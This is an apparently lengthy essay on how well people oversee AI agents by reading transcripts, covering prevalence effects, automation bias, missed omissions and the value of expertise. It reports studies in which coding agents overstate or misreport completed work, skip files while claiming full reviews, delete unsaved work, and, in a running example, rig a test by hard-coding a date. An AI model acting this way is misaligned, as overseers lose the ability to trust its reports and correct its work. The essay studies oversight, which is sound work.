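Suppose ten of 10,000 transcripts are faulty. A reader who flags 80% of faulty transcripts and 5% of sound ones will flag eight of the faulty ones and about 500 of the 9,990 sound ones. This reader's sensitivity, d′, is z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49.

Suppose the same reader becomes stricter and flags only 0.5% of sound transcripts. If d′ stays at 2.49, z(H) is 2.487 − 2.576 = −0.089, which gives a hit rate of 46%.

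| | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| Faulty transcripts flagged, of 10 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Sound transcripts flagged, of 9,990 | about 500 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.6% | 8.5% |

The strict reader looks more competent to colleagues. About one flag in 12 is correct, compared with one in 63 for the lenient reader, and there are 450 fewer false alarms to investigate. But the strict reader misses more than half of the faults. For each extra fault the lenient reader catches, they raise about 134 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if the fault is a stolen password but not if it is a miscounted file.

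If all mistakes count equally, it also makes sense to become stricter when faults are rare. Sound runs are 999 times as common as faulty ones, so to make as few wrong verdicts as possible, a reader should flag a transcript only when its evidence is at least 999 times as likely to appear in a faulty run as in a sound one. In the simple model with two equal normal curves, the natural logarithm of that ratio equals c × d′, so the best criterion is 6.91 ÷ 2.49, or about 2.8. A reader who used it would catch fewer than one of the ten faults. A reader who flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time. A company that judges its overseers by overall accuracy therefore rewards them for using a criterion so strict that they miss almost every fault.

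Filtering makes faults less rare. If a second person reads only the 508 transcripts that the lenient reader flagged, 1.6% of them are faulty, 16 times the original share. But that is still rarer than in most of the low-prevalence searches that Caruso and colleagues analysed, where targets appeared in 2–5% of cases and people became much stricter about reporting them.

### How often coding agents mislead their users

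How rare faults are for an overseer depends on what counts as a fault. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents and took one work report from each where they could. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done, and a second verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more.

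This broad definition covers a wrong count of files as well as a false claim that a program works. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these claims accompanied substantial real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the developer's request remained unfinished.

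A second estimate counts only misreports that developers visibly challenged. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, then ran a second check that discarded nearly half of the candidates. An agent misreported its own work in 22.6% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, or about 3,600. These came from at most 18% of sessions, since some sessions may have had more than one. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, because this method misses every false report that the developer believed.

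The two estimates are not independent, because all of Yang and colleagues' sessions and 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' come from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of sessions from open-source developers. Developers who share their logs may also use agents differently from people working on private company code.

In a laboratory test, AI agents often misreported how much of a set of files they had reviewed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for them to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The researchers chose a task that invites shortcuts, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use.

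Serious harm is far less common. Tang and colleagues classed only 11 of their episodes as damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting a developer's unsaved work. That is at most one session in about 1,900 (0.05%), even rarer than the faults in the 10,000 transcripts. Overstated claims are not rare, so if an overseer misses many of them, the prevalence effect is unlikely to be the main reason. The effect matters much more to someone watching for deleted work or stolen data.

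### Checking less, and deferring to a verdict

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right. Automation bias means deferring to a system's verdict even when the available evidence contradicts it. Mitchell and colleagues list both among the habits that make people poor overseers of AI agents. The prevalence effect does not depend on trust in a machine, and would arise just as readily if people had written all the transcripts.

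Any of the three could cause an overseer to miss the rigged test in the sales-report transcript. With the prevalence effect, they read step 8, find it slightly suspicious and let it pass, because edits like that have nearly always been harmless. With complacency, they never read step 8, because the agent's last 50 runs were fine. With automation bias, they read step 8 and suspect it, but defer to an automated monitor that has marked the run as safe.

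Complacency and the effect of prevalence are hard to separate in practice, because a reliable agent makes few faults. An experimenter could keep the number of faults the same and tell some readers that the agent is reliable and others that it is not. A difference between the groups would point to complacency. Changing the number of faults without saying anything about the agent would be a better test of prevalence. Adding a monitor's verdict to some transcripts would test for automation bias.

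The largest experiment on people supervising a coding agent mixes several of these causes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

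Rarity, complacency or tiredness could each explain that decline. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it ran the experiment while preparing to replace manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. But they missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so people could do much better on their own code and still do badly.

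Ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. That number alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do not trust whatever it proposes. They seem to scrutinize only decisions that look important, and a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones does not look important.

### Are experts safer from over-trust?

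The best evidence that they are comes from radiology. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

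| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equal when the advice was good. When it was bad, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Each group was small, and the comparison does not show how each would have rated the same images without advice. Some of the experienced radiologists' advantage may therefore come from skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to a machine's opinion.

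Evidence from coding agents is more mixed, and most of it concerns experience with the tool. In an analysis of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic published in early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so over 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

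Experienced users may interrupt more because they have stopped checking every step and now watch for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. But interruptions would rise somewhat even if vigilance stayed the same or fell, because someone who approves each command can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. The figures also do not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many faults they let through. In addition, people who reach 750 sessions are likely to be those who trusted the agent from the start.

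Domain knowledge also gives only limited protection against over-reliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied on AI too much, especially when the work was slightly outside what they knew. One example is the developer who used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a language new to them. Such a person is skilled enough to feel qualified to judge the code but may not know which details of Go tend to cause errors.

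When experts resist bad advice, confidence might be the reason. If people follow a machine when they trust it more than themselves, a veteran who feels sure of a diagnosis would overrule the AI, while a trainee would defer to it. This explanation is plausible for the mammograms, but showing that veterans are more confident would not be enough to confirm it, because they are also more often right. Veterans whose confidence is justified might resist bad advice because they see what is wrong with it.

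Confidence without that knowledge could have the opposite effect. Someone who feels able to spot any problem at a glance has less reason to read closely, so confidence can worsen complacency even while making people less likely to defer to a verdict. Experts' confidence is not always a good guide either. Strong chess players greatly overestimated how many of their peers would find the shorter mate, and programmers have been highly confident about code after missing its defects.

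To separate confidence from skill, an experimenter could have readers judge each transcript and rate their confidence before they see a monitor's verdict, then let them change their answer. If experts and novices who were equally confident at first gave way to wrong verdicts equally often, confidence would account for the difference between the two groups. If the experts still held out more often, something else would have to explain it, such as knowing which kinds of fault the monitor tends to miss. The experimenter should also show some readers the verdict first, because people agree more readily with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. Comparing experts' answers in the two orders would show how much of their independence they keep when they see the monitor's verdict first.

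## Missing steps: noticing what the reasoning leaves out

An overseer could read every line of the sales-report transcript, distrust the agent, ignore the monitor's verdict, and still not notice that the agent never compared the new sales figures with the old ones. To notice this, the overseer has to think of a step that isn't in the transcript. Experts ought to be good at this, because they know which steps belong in a sound run. But the same knowledge could lead them to assume the agent did the missing step.

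### Why an absence is harder to find

Even with simple shapes, people find a missing part more slowly than an added one. In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) had eight students search displays of up to 12 circles. In one condition the students looked for a circle with a short line through its edge among plain circles, and in the other for a plain circle among circles with lines.

Each extra circle added about 4 milliseconds to the time the students took to find the one with the line, so they hardly had to search. When they were looking for the plain circle, the one without a line, each extra circle added about 20 milliseconds. When there was no plain circle to find, each added 39 milliseconds. We would expect this roughly twofold difference if the students checked the circles one by one and stopped at the target, which on average they would reach halfway through. They missed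 13.9% of the plain circles in displays of 12, while error rates in all other conditions stayed below 4%.

Treisman and Souther propose that the visual system registers simple features, such as lines, across the whole display at once, before working out which object each belongs to. A single line among plain circles therefore shows that the target is present. When 11 circles have lines, the display is full of lines whether or not the twelfth has one, so the viewer has to check the circles individually.

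Reading a transcript is a very different task, but the students' task was easier because they knew exactly what would be missing and had intact examples to compare against. An overseer has to work out which steps to check for and then check for them.

Experts can fail to notice that something large and familiar is missing. The radiologist E. James Potchen reported in 2006 that about 60% of radiologists who read one chest X-ray did not notice that it lacked a collarbone. Every radiologist knows that people have two collarbones, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this.

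Absence may not fully explain these misses either. Hults and colleagues cite a study in which only about 25% of initial radiology reports mentioned a patient's extra rib. Doctors had ordered those CT scans for other reasons, and an extra rib is often harmless, so some radiologists may have seen it and left it out. Still, radiologists presumably don't count ribs or collarbones unless they have a reason to.

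### 800 people, one chain of reasoning each

*Critical or Compliant?* measured how often people notice missing steps in AI reasoning. The researchers took 400 scenarios, each a picture with a short description of a social situation, and had a model reason step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They left some chains of reasoning sound. In others they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text so that it still read smoothly, reversed a claim so that the chain contradicted itself, or added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Each scenario had one version with the verdict that the source dataset gives as correct and one with the opposite verdict.

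They then showed one chain each to 800 American crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay). The workers first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. Because each person saw only one chain, nobody could learn from earlier chains what sort of error to expect.

| Chain of reasoning | Flagged as faulty (95% confidence interval) | Approximate d′ | Flagged, verdict correct | Flagged, verdict incorrect |
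|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% (9.6–19.8) | | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% (32.6–46.6) | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% (62.6–75.4) | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% (59.5–72.6) | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

The d′ values measure how well readers told faulty chains from sound ones, and they are calculated from the flagging rates. For missing steps, z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.155) is −1.02, a difference of 0.75. Normally d′ describes one reader who judges many cases, but these values treat the whole crowd as one reader with one threshold. Some people flag readily and others hardly ever, and pooling them usually makes d′ too low. The calculation also assumes two normal curves of equal width and the same threshold for every type of error. The shared threshold is reasonable here because nobody knew which type of error they would get.

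The least certain input is the false-alarm rate for sound chains. At the two ends of its confidence interval, d′ for missing steps would be about 1.0 or 0.6. But the gap of 0.7 to 0.8 between missing steps and the other errors doesn't depend on this rate, because the same rate enters all three calculations and cancels out when they are compared.

People flagged more of everything when the verdict was incorrect. For missing steps, hits rose from 31% to 48%, but false alarms rose from 4% to 27%, so d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people readier to object without helping them see what was missing. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 4% is based on only a handful of people.

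Confident wording made people less likely to flag a chain, especially one with a missing step. They flagged 50.4% of chains hedged with words such as "might", 47.0% of neutral chains and 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely". These figures seem to include sound chains, because people flagged about 58% of the faulty ones overall. If so, some of the drop may have occurred because people were generally reluctant to object to confident text, not because they were worse at spotting errors.

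The study can't show whether expertise helps, because the researchers didn't measure it in their workers. Moral arguments are also an awkward test, since people can reasonably disagree about which steps an argument needs. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show what the person objected to. Some of the hits probably came from people who disliked the verdict and never saw the gap, while some of the misses may have come from people who saw the gap but didn't consider it "a factual or logical error".

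Results from AI models make that last possibility more plausible. Six models that answered the same question flagged 30–68% of the chains with missing steps, 70–94% of those with contradictions and 50–88% of those with invented details. The researchers then tried other wordings on a model. With the original wording, it flagged 31% of missing steps and 20% of sound chains. When given definitions of the three error types, it flagged 79% of missing steps and no more sound chains than before. When told to check specifically for a missing premise, it flagged 90% of missing steps but also half the sound chains, and it caught fewer contradictions and invented details. The researchers did not try the other wordings on people.

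The researchers think people and models share the weakness because a reader can point to a contradiction or an invention in the text, but not to an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The models scored a sound note and a copy with one error. The faulty copy scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. They did not use extended reasoning, so other set-ups might do better.

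### The case for experts

People learn much of what a sound run contains from experience in the subject. Someone who has never worked on a report script has little to compare the sales-report run with. A novice might see a rigged test and find it strange, but a missing step leaves no line for them to question. Expertise should therefore matter more for missing steps than for any other kind of anomaly.

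Practice might also make missing steps faster to notice. Treisman and Souther tested people with little practice, but they mention earlier work in which long practice with a fixed set of letters turned a slow, item-by-item search into a fast one. An overseer who has read hundreds of runs in which an agent changed something and reported success without checking it might come to recognise that sequence at a glance, as a familiar pattern. This could work only for omissions that recur in much the same form.

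Some evidence about experts comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, who asked 20 primary care doctors to deal with 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, as epocrates reports, and the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

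But Fox and colleagues point out that these doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Among the crowd workers, the gap between missing steps and other errors was nearly 30 percentage points. Medical knowledge may have made up for the extra difficulty of omissions. The doctors may also have read too fast to catch much of anything, since they did no better on omissions than the crowd workers. The study had no untrained readers for comparison, and 20 doctors with four faulty drafts each is a small sample. Fox and colleagues call the comparison "indicative only".

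The argument also doesn't account for missing steps that people can notice without expertise. The company told the agent not to change the figures, so anyone who remembers that instruction can ask whether the agent checked the figures.

### How an expert might fill the gap

Nobody spells out every premise in ordinary reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* suggests that some workers in its study accepted incomplete chains of reasoning because the missing step seemed too obvious to mention. More steps are obvious to an expert than to a novice, so experts might let more gaps pass.

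Experts are used to records with gaps. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. In one of the two collections of notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Some of these omissions are acceptable in a concise note. A doctor who works with such notes learns that they leave out a good deal of what happened.

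That habit is risky with an agent's transcript, which contains a log of actions as well as reasoning text. The agent may have considered something that its reasoning text skips, but if a complete log contains no comparison of the sales figures, the agent didn't make one. A reader who assumes in both cases that the agent did the missing step will excuse real omissions.

A reader can fill a gap knowingly or without realising it. One overseer might see that the comparison is absent and decide that it doesn't matter. Another might not notice and later remember the comparison as having happened, much as a chess master who stored only the label of a familiar formation might recall a pawn that wasn't there on its usual square. If an experimenter later asked, "Did the agent compare the new figures with the old ones?", only the second overseer would say yes. Some people tend to say yes to any question,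 so the experimenter should also ask about steps that neither happened nor belonged in the run. If experts falsely remember the expected steps more often than novices do, but not the irrelevant ones, they are filling in from memory.

Other parts of a record can make an omission easier to miss. In one of Fox and colleagues' test notes, a critical finding was missing from the examination record, but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it. The note read normally, and none of their AI checkers flagged the omission. A human expert might likewise miss a skipped check if the closing summary reads as though someone had made it.

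### Code and papers with something missing

Code review offers better evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough. In Spadini and colleagues' experiment, few developers noticed a missing check for an empty value unless they had seen a comment about a similar omission. A single comment could hardly have taught them what such a check is for, so most of the developers who saw no comment probably also knew but didn't think to look.

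There is less evidence from scientific peer review, partly because recent experiments with planted faults have concentrated on AI reviewers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), researchers planted faulty logic in papers and found no significant effect on AI-written reviews. For *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers planted flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments, and human reviewers confirmed that the flaws were real by comparing the sound and flawed designs side by side. This comparison makes a missing control group visible, so it did not test whether people would notice the omission unaided.

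Comparisons of human and AI reviewers suggest that people contribute knowledge of what should be there. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lists 271 issues that human reviewers of statistical analyses raised and four AI agents all missed. Some were as simple as missing captions, and others required subject knowledge beyond the code. But expert reviewers also miss things. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One said an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that no human reviewer had. Another wrote that human reviews contain points that "can only come from years of experience" but are less thorough. These comments don't show how often experts overlook an omission.

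The findings on both radiologists and developers suggest that expertise limits which missing steps a reader can find, but that readers also need some reason to look for them.

### The missing comparison in the sales report

The request can supply that reason. A reader could look for the lines that satisfy each part of it. The company wanted the report to run faster and give the same figures as before. The timings at steps 3 and 6 show that it runs faster, but no line shows that the figures are the same. A reader doesn't need to know programming to find this gap.

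A programmer might even be more likely to overlook the missing step. Programmers know that tests often compare a script's output with the correct output, so when all the tests pass at step 11, they may assume that these tests cover the sales figures. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as proof that code was right. But the only test described in the transcript checks the date in the heading.

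A reader needs domain knowledge to judge which comparison the agent should have made. Suppose the agent had added up the company's sales before and after the change and found the same total. The totals would match even if the new query dropped shops that sold nothing. Most people without programming experience would probably be satisfied with the match, but a programmer who knows that queries often fail this way would want to compare the figures shop by shop, and would see the lack of that comparison as a missing step.

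An experimenter could therefore give programmers and novices three versions of the transcript: one in which the agent makes no comparison, one in which it compares only the totals, and one in which it compares every shop. Programmers should be more likely than novices to object to the version that compares only the totals. If they are less likely to object to the version with no comparison, they are probably supplying the missing comparison themselves. Both results could occur in the same experiment, and a single score for "missing steps" would hide them.

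Finding a missing step also requires the whole record. When Fox and colleagues asked a doctor to judge whether certain omissions were real, the doctor declined to rule on one because the page showed only part of the note. Staff at AI companies may face the same problem when they start from an AI-written summary. If a summary of the sales-report run doesn't mention comparing the figures, the agent may have skipped that step or the summary may have left it out, and even an expert would have to open the transcript to find out which.

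## Which kinds of experience help with AI transcripts

An expert who opens the full record of the sales-report run might know databases well, use coding agents every day, or have read hundreds of agent transcripts looking for faults. Most of the older experiments compared people with and without a single skill, so they don't show which kind of experience an overseer needs. Studies of people checking AI work have begun to measure some of these backgrounds separately. In the most direct of these studies, domain knowledge helped people find faults in an agent's code, and experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Almost no studies have tested whether experience reading transcripts helps, so arguments for or against it rely partly on what psychologists know about when experience leads to good judgement.

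### Thirty-six programmers and an agent's silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short tasks each to 36 people who knew some Python. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write one function, such as one that calculates how much each club member owes. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The code had to pass hidden checks before they could submit it, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

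The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect that made the checks fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements but didn't make the checks fail. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

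Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). More skilled programmers fixed more of them.

| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend is probably real (a correlation of 0.34, p = .041), but the percentages for the two small groups are rough. Each person faced two silent defects, so the beginners' figure amounts to about two of 12 and the advanced programmers' to about eight of 14. Participants had to repair the defect, so merely being quick to find fault would not have raised anyone's score. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged two classes when one ended exactly when the next began.

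People who often delegated multi-step work to AI agents did no better than people who seldom did (p > .48). But with only 36 people, the result is still compatible with a benefit as large as the one for programming skill. The study gives decent evidence that domain knowledge helps, but only weak evidence that experience with AI agents doesn't.

#### Checking something, and checking the right thing

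Most of the misses came from people who had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 attempts from the agent's first output to the end of the task. In 65 of them, the participant did something beyond running the required checks, but only 40 included a check aimed at something that could plausibly go wrong in the task. The other checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 attempts the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

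Domain knowledge probably matters most in the drop from 65 to 40, because a person has to think of refunds before testing one. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated upper-case and lower-case versions of a word as the same, which is similar to spotting a missing step. The participant tested this and found the defect. But the published counts do not separate beginners from advanced programmers, so they do not show at which stage the beginners fell behind.

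Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying misses. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a miss.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. So a manager learns little when an overseer is sure that a run is sound, but learns more when the same overseer admits to having checked it less carefully than usual. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must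 have gone into the repair.

#### One sound task may be enough to relax

Recent experience may matter as well as years of experience. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a blatant one, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

These results suggest but don't establish that a visible failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them, which would fit the evidence that people check a reliable system less. The surprising 9% figure comes from only 11 attempts by six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants who met the silent defect before any blatant one in that round fixed about 39%, so a recent failure raised detection only modestly, if at all.

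These participants were 25 years old on average, and "advanced" meant being able to write complex programs comfortably. They judged short pieces of code and an agent's replies. This is much like a developer checking an agent's work, but less like an overseer reading 300 steps of reasoning and actions.

### Eighty readers and the sentences a model depended on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand the reasoning text itself by asking them which earlier sentence a later sentence depended on. To find the right answer, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They set the models to pick the most probable continuation every time, so random variation could not cause a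 change.

The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 primary-school maths problems. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. One problem was to work out how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning is below, slightly shortened, with the four possible answers marked A to D.

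1. (A) James is doing sprints.
2. (B) He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
3. The task is to find the total for a week.
4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. (D) The components come first.
6. He does three sprints a session, three times a week.
7. Target sentence: "Each sprint is 60 meters."

Readers had to pick the sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw that without that sentence, the model would have begun its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". The correct answer was C.

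The model could still state the 60 metres without B because the problem also gives that figure, although its presence in B makes B a tempting choice. C contains no information about James, but without it the model stopped listing the facts and started to plan.

On average, readers got 29.0% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%. The best reader scored 48%. Background made no detectable difference.

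| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or maths, against other degrees | 28% and 30% |
| Master's degree against bachelor's degree | 29% and 28% |
| Familiar with AI reasoning text (68 people) against unfamiliar (12 people) | 29% and 30% |

People who used AI several times a day did no better than occasional users, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

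On half the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same answer, so they were not simply guessing, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than chance. They seem to have shared an idea of how the parts of reasoning connect, and this idea led them to wrong answers on Qwen3-32B's texts. Adding more readers of the same kind would not correct an error they all make.

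#### How much this matters to an overseer

The test defines dependence narrowly. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the model relied on the fact. A reader who chose B could have been marked wrong even if the model did use the figure of 60 metres. A deletion can also alter what the model writes next without altering its answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and the test did not measure whether they would have failed without the crucial sentences.

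An overseer also seldom needs to know which sentence led to which. They can object to the hard-coded date at step 8 of the sales-report transcript just by seeing what it does to the test. Readers got connections between sentences wrong, which is a bigger problem for someone who goes on to explain the step, for example by deciding that the agent rigged the test because it had earlier noted how slow the script was.

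Levy and colleagues found no benefit from domain knowledge or tool experience, but the maths was easy enough that domain knowledge would have helped little. Being familiar with reasoning text is also very different from having practised finding faults in it. Their experiment does not show whether people could learn this task if someone told them the right answers.

### What frequent chatbot users do recognise

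People who use AI a lot can learn to distinguish its writing from human writing very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of a series of magazine and news articles. Half were AI-written, each with the same title and subtitle as a human-written one. Five of the readers often used chatbots for writing and editing, while four others used them only for other things or not at all.

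On the first 60 articles, the frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI-written ones and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. The other group caught 56.7% and mistook about 52%. Those average rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. Both groups felt confident (4.4 and 4.0 out of 5). Over 300 articles, including some that the researchers had tried to disguise, the majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong once. The researchers neither trained them nor told them which answers were right.

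The frequent users looked for particular habits of AI writing, such as the words "crucial" and "testament", lists that always had three items, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. Readers without that experience treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. One frequent user had learned to suspect certain names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o.

These results differ so much from those of Levy and colleagues partly because the tasks differ. An author's habits show up throughout an article, so a reader who misses one sign will see another. People who edit AI text for a living also know where it came from, so they constantly see labelled examples. People who read reasoning text in the ordinary way get no such labels, because they never learn which sentence the next one depended on.

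Recognising AI style is of limited use to overseers because they already know that an AI wrote most of what they are reading. It could conceivably help them notice a passage from another source, such as instructions an outsider planted in a file the agent opened. Russell and colleagues did not test anything like this or check whether the articles were accurate.

#### Scientists who did not check the citations

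Long experience in a subject did not lead scientists to check for a notorious fault of chatbots. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to question an AI system about papers they had written. Without being prompted, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. They checked numbers, figures and technical terms against the originals.

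Only one of the ten set out to check whether the citations were correct, although the system tended to invent parts of them. Another noticed a problem by chance, because the system had got their own name wrong. When the researchers then gave the ten a checklist that asked about invented citations, at least five found some.

Domain knowledge worked well for catching scientific errors. To check the citations, the scientists needed to know how such systems tend to fail and to think checking was worth the trouble. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity and tedium both contributed to citations going unchecked. Three of the ten scientists regularly used AI for scholarly work, so experience with the tools evidently did not guarantee that they would check citations. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly weak model, so we can infer little from it about how often current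 systems invent citations, but the scientists' habits are less likely to depend on the model.

### When psychologists trust an expert's intuition

Experience made editors very good at recognising AI writing, but it didn't help people judge how reasoning steps connect. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is a well-known attempt to explain such contrasts. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They concluded that intuition is a form of recognition, much like a chess master's grasp of a familiar position. It deserves trust only if the situation offers regular cues to what is going on and the person has had a proper chance to learn those cues through practice and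 good feedback.

The work of nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Infections have early signs, and the test later showed the nurses whether they had been right. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the task, because large historical events are too complicated to offer reliable cues. Cues don't have to be certain, though. Poker players can develop skill because the odds are stable, even though they never know what card will come next.

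Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens "wicked". His example was an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

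People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Their confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, and weak evidence can fit together perfectly. An agent's transcript is likely to inspire more confidence than it should, because its steps are orderly and its closing summary repeats their conclusions. Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had this kind of misplaced confidence.

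### Does reading transcripts meet those conditions?

The argument against trusting experienced readers is that their intuition about what went wrong in a run deserves no more trust than a beginner's. Such intuition deserves trust only if transcripts contain regular cues and readers find out whether their earlier judgements were right. Neither condition is met, the argument goes, because reasoning text does not reliably show what drove the model, which makes the cues irregular, and overseers rarely learn what they missed, which leaves them without useful feedback.

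#### Are the cues regular?

Recent research gives considerable support to the claim that correct answers can come with invalid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial maths problems in which a program can check every step of the reasoning. The models learned only from valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, only 0.5% of the correct answers had invalid reasoning. On problems that needed 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

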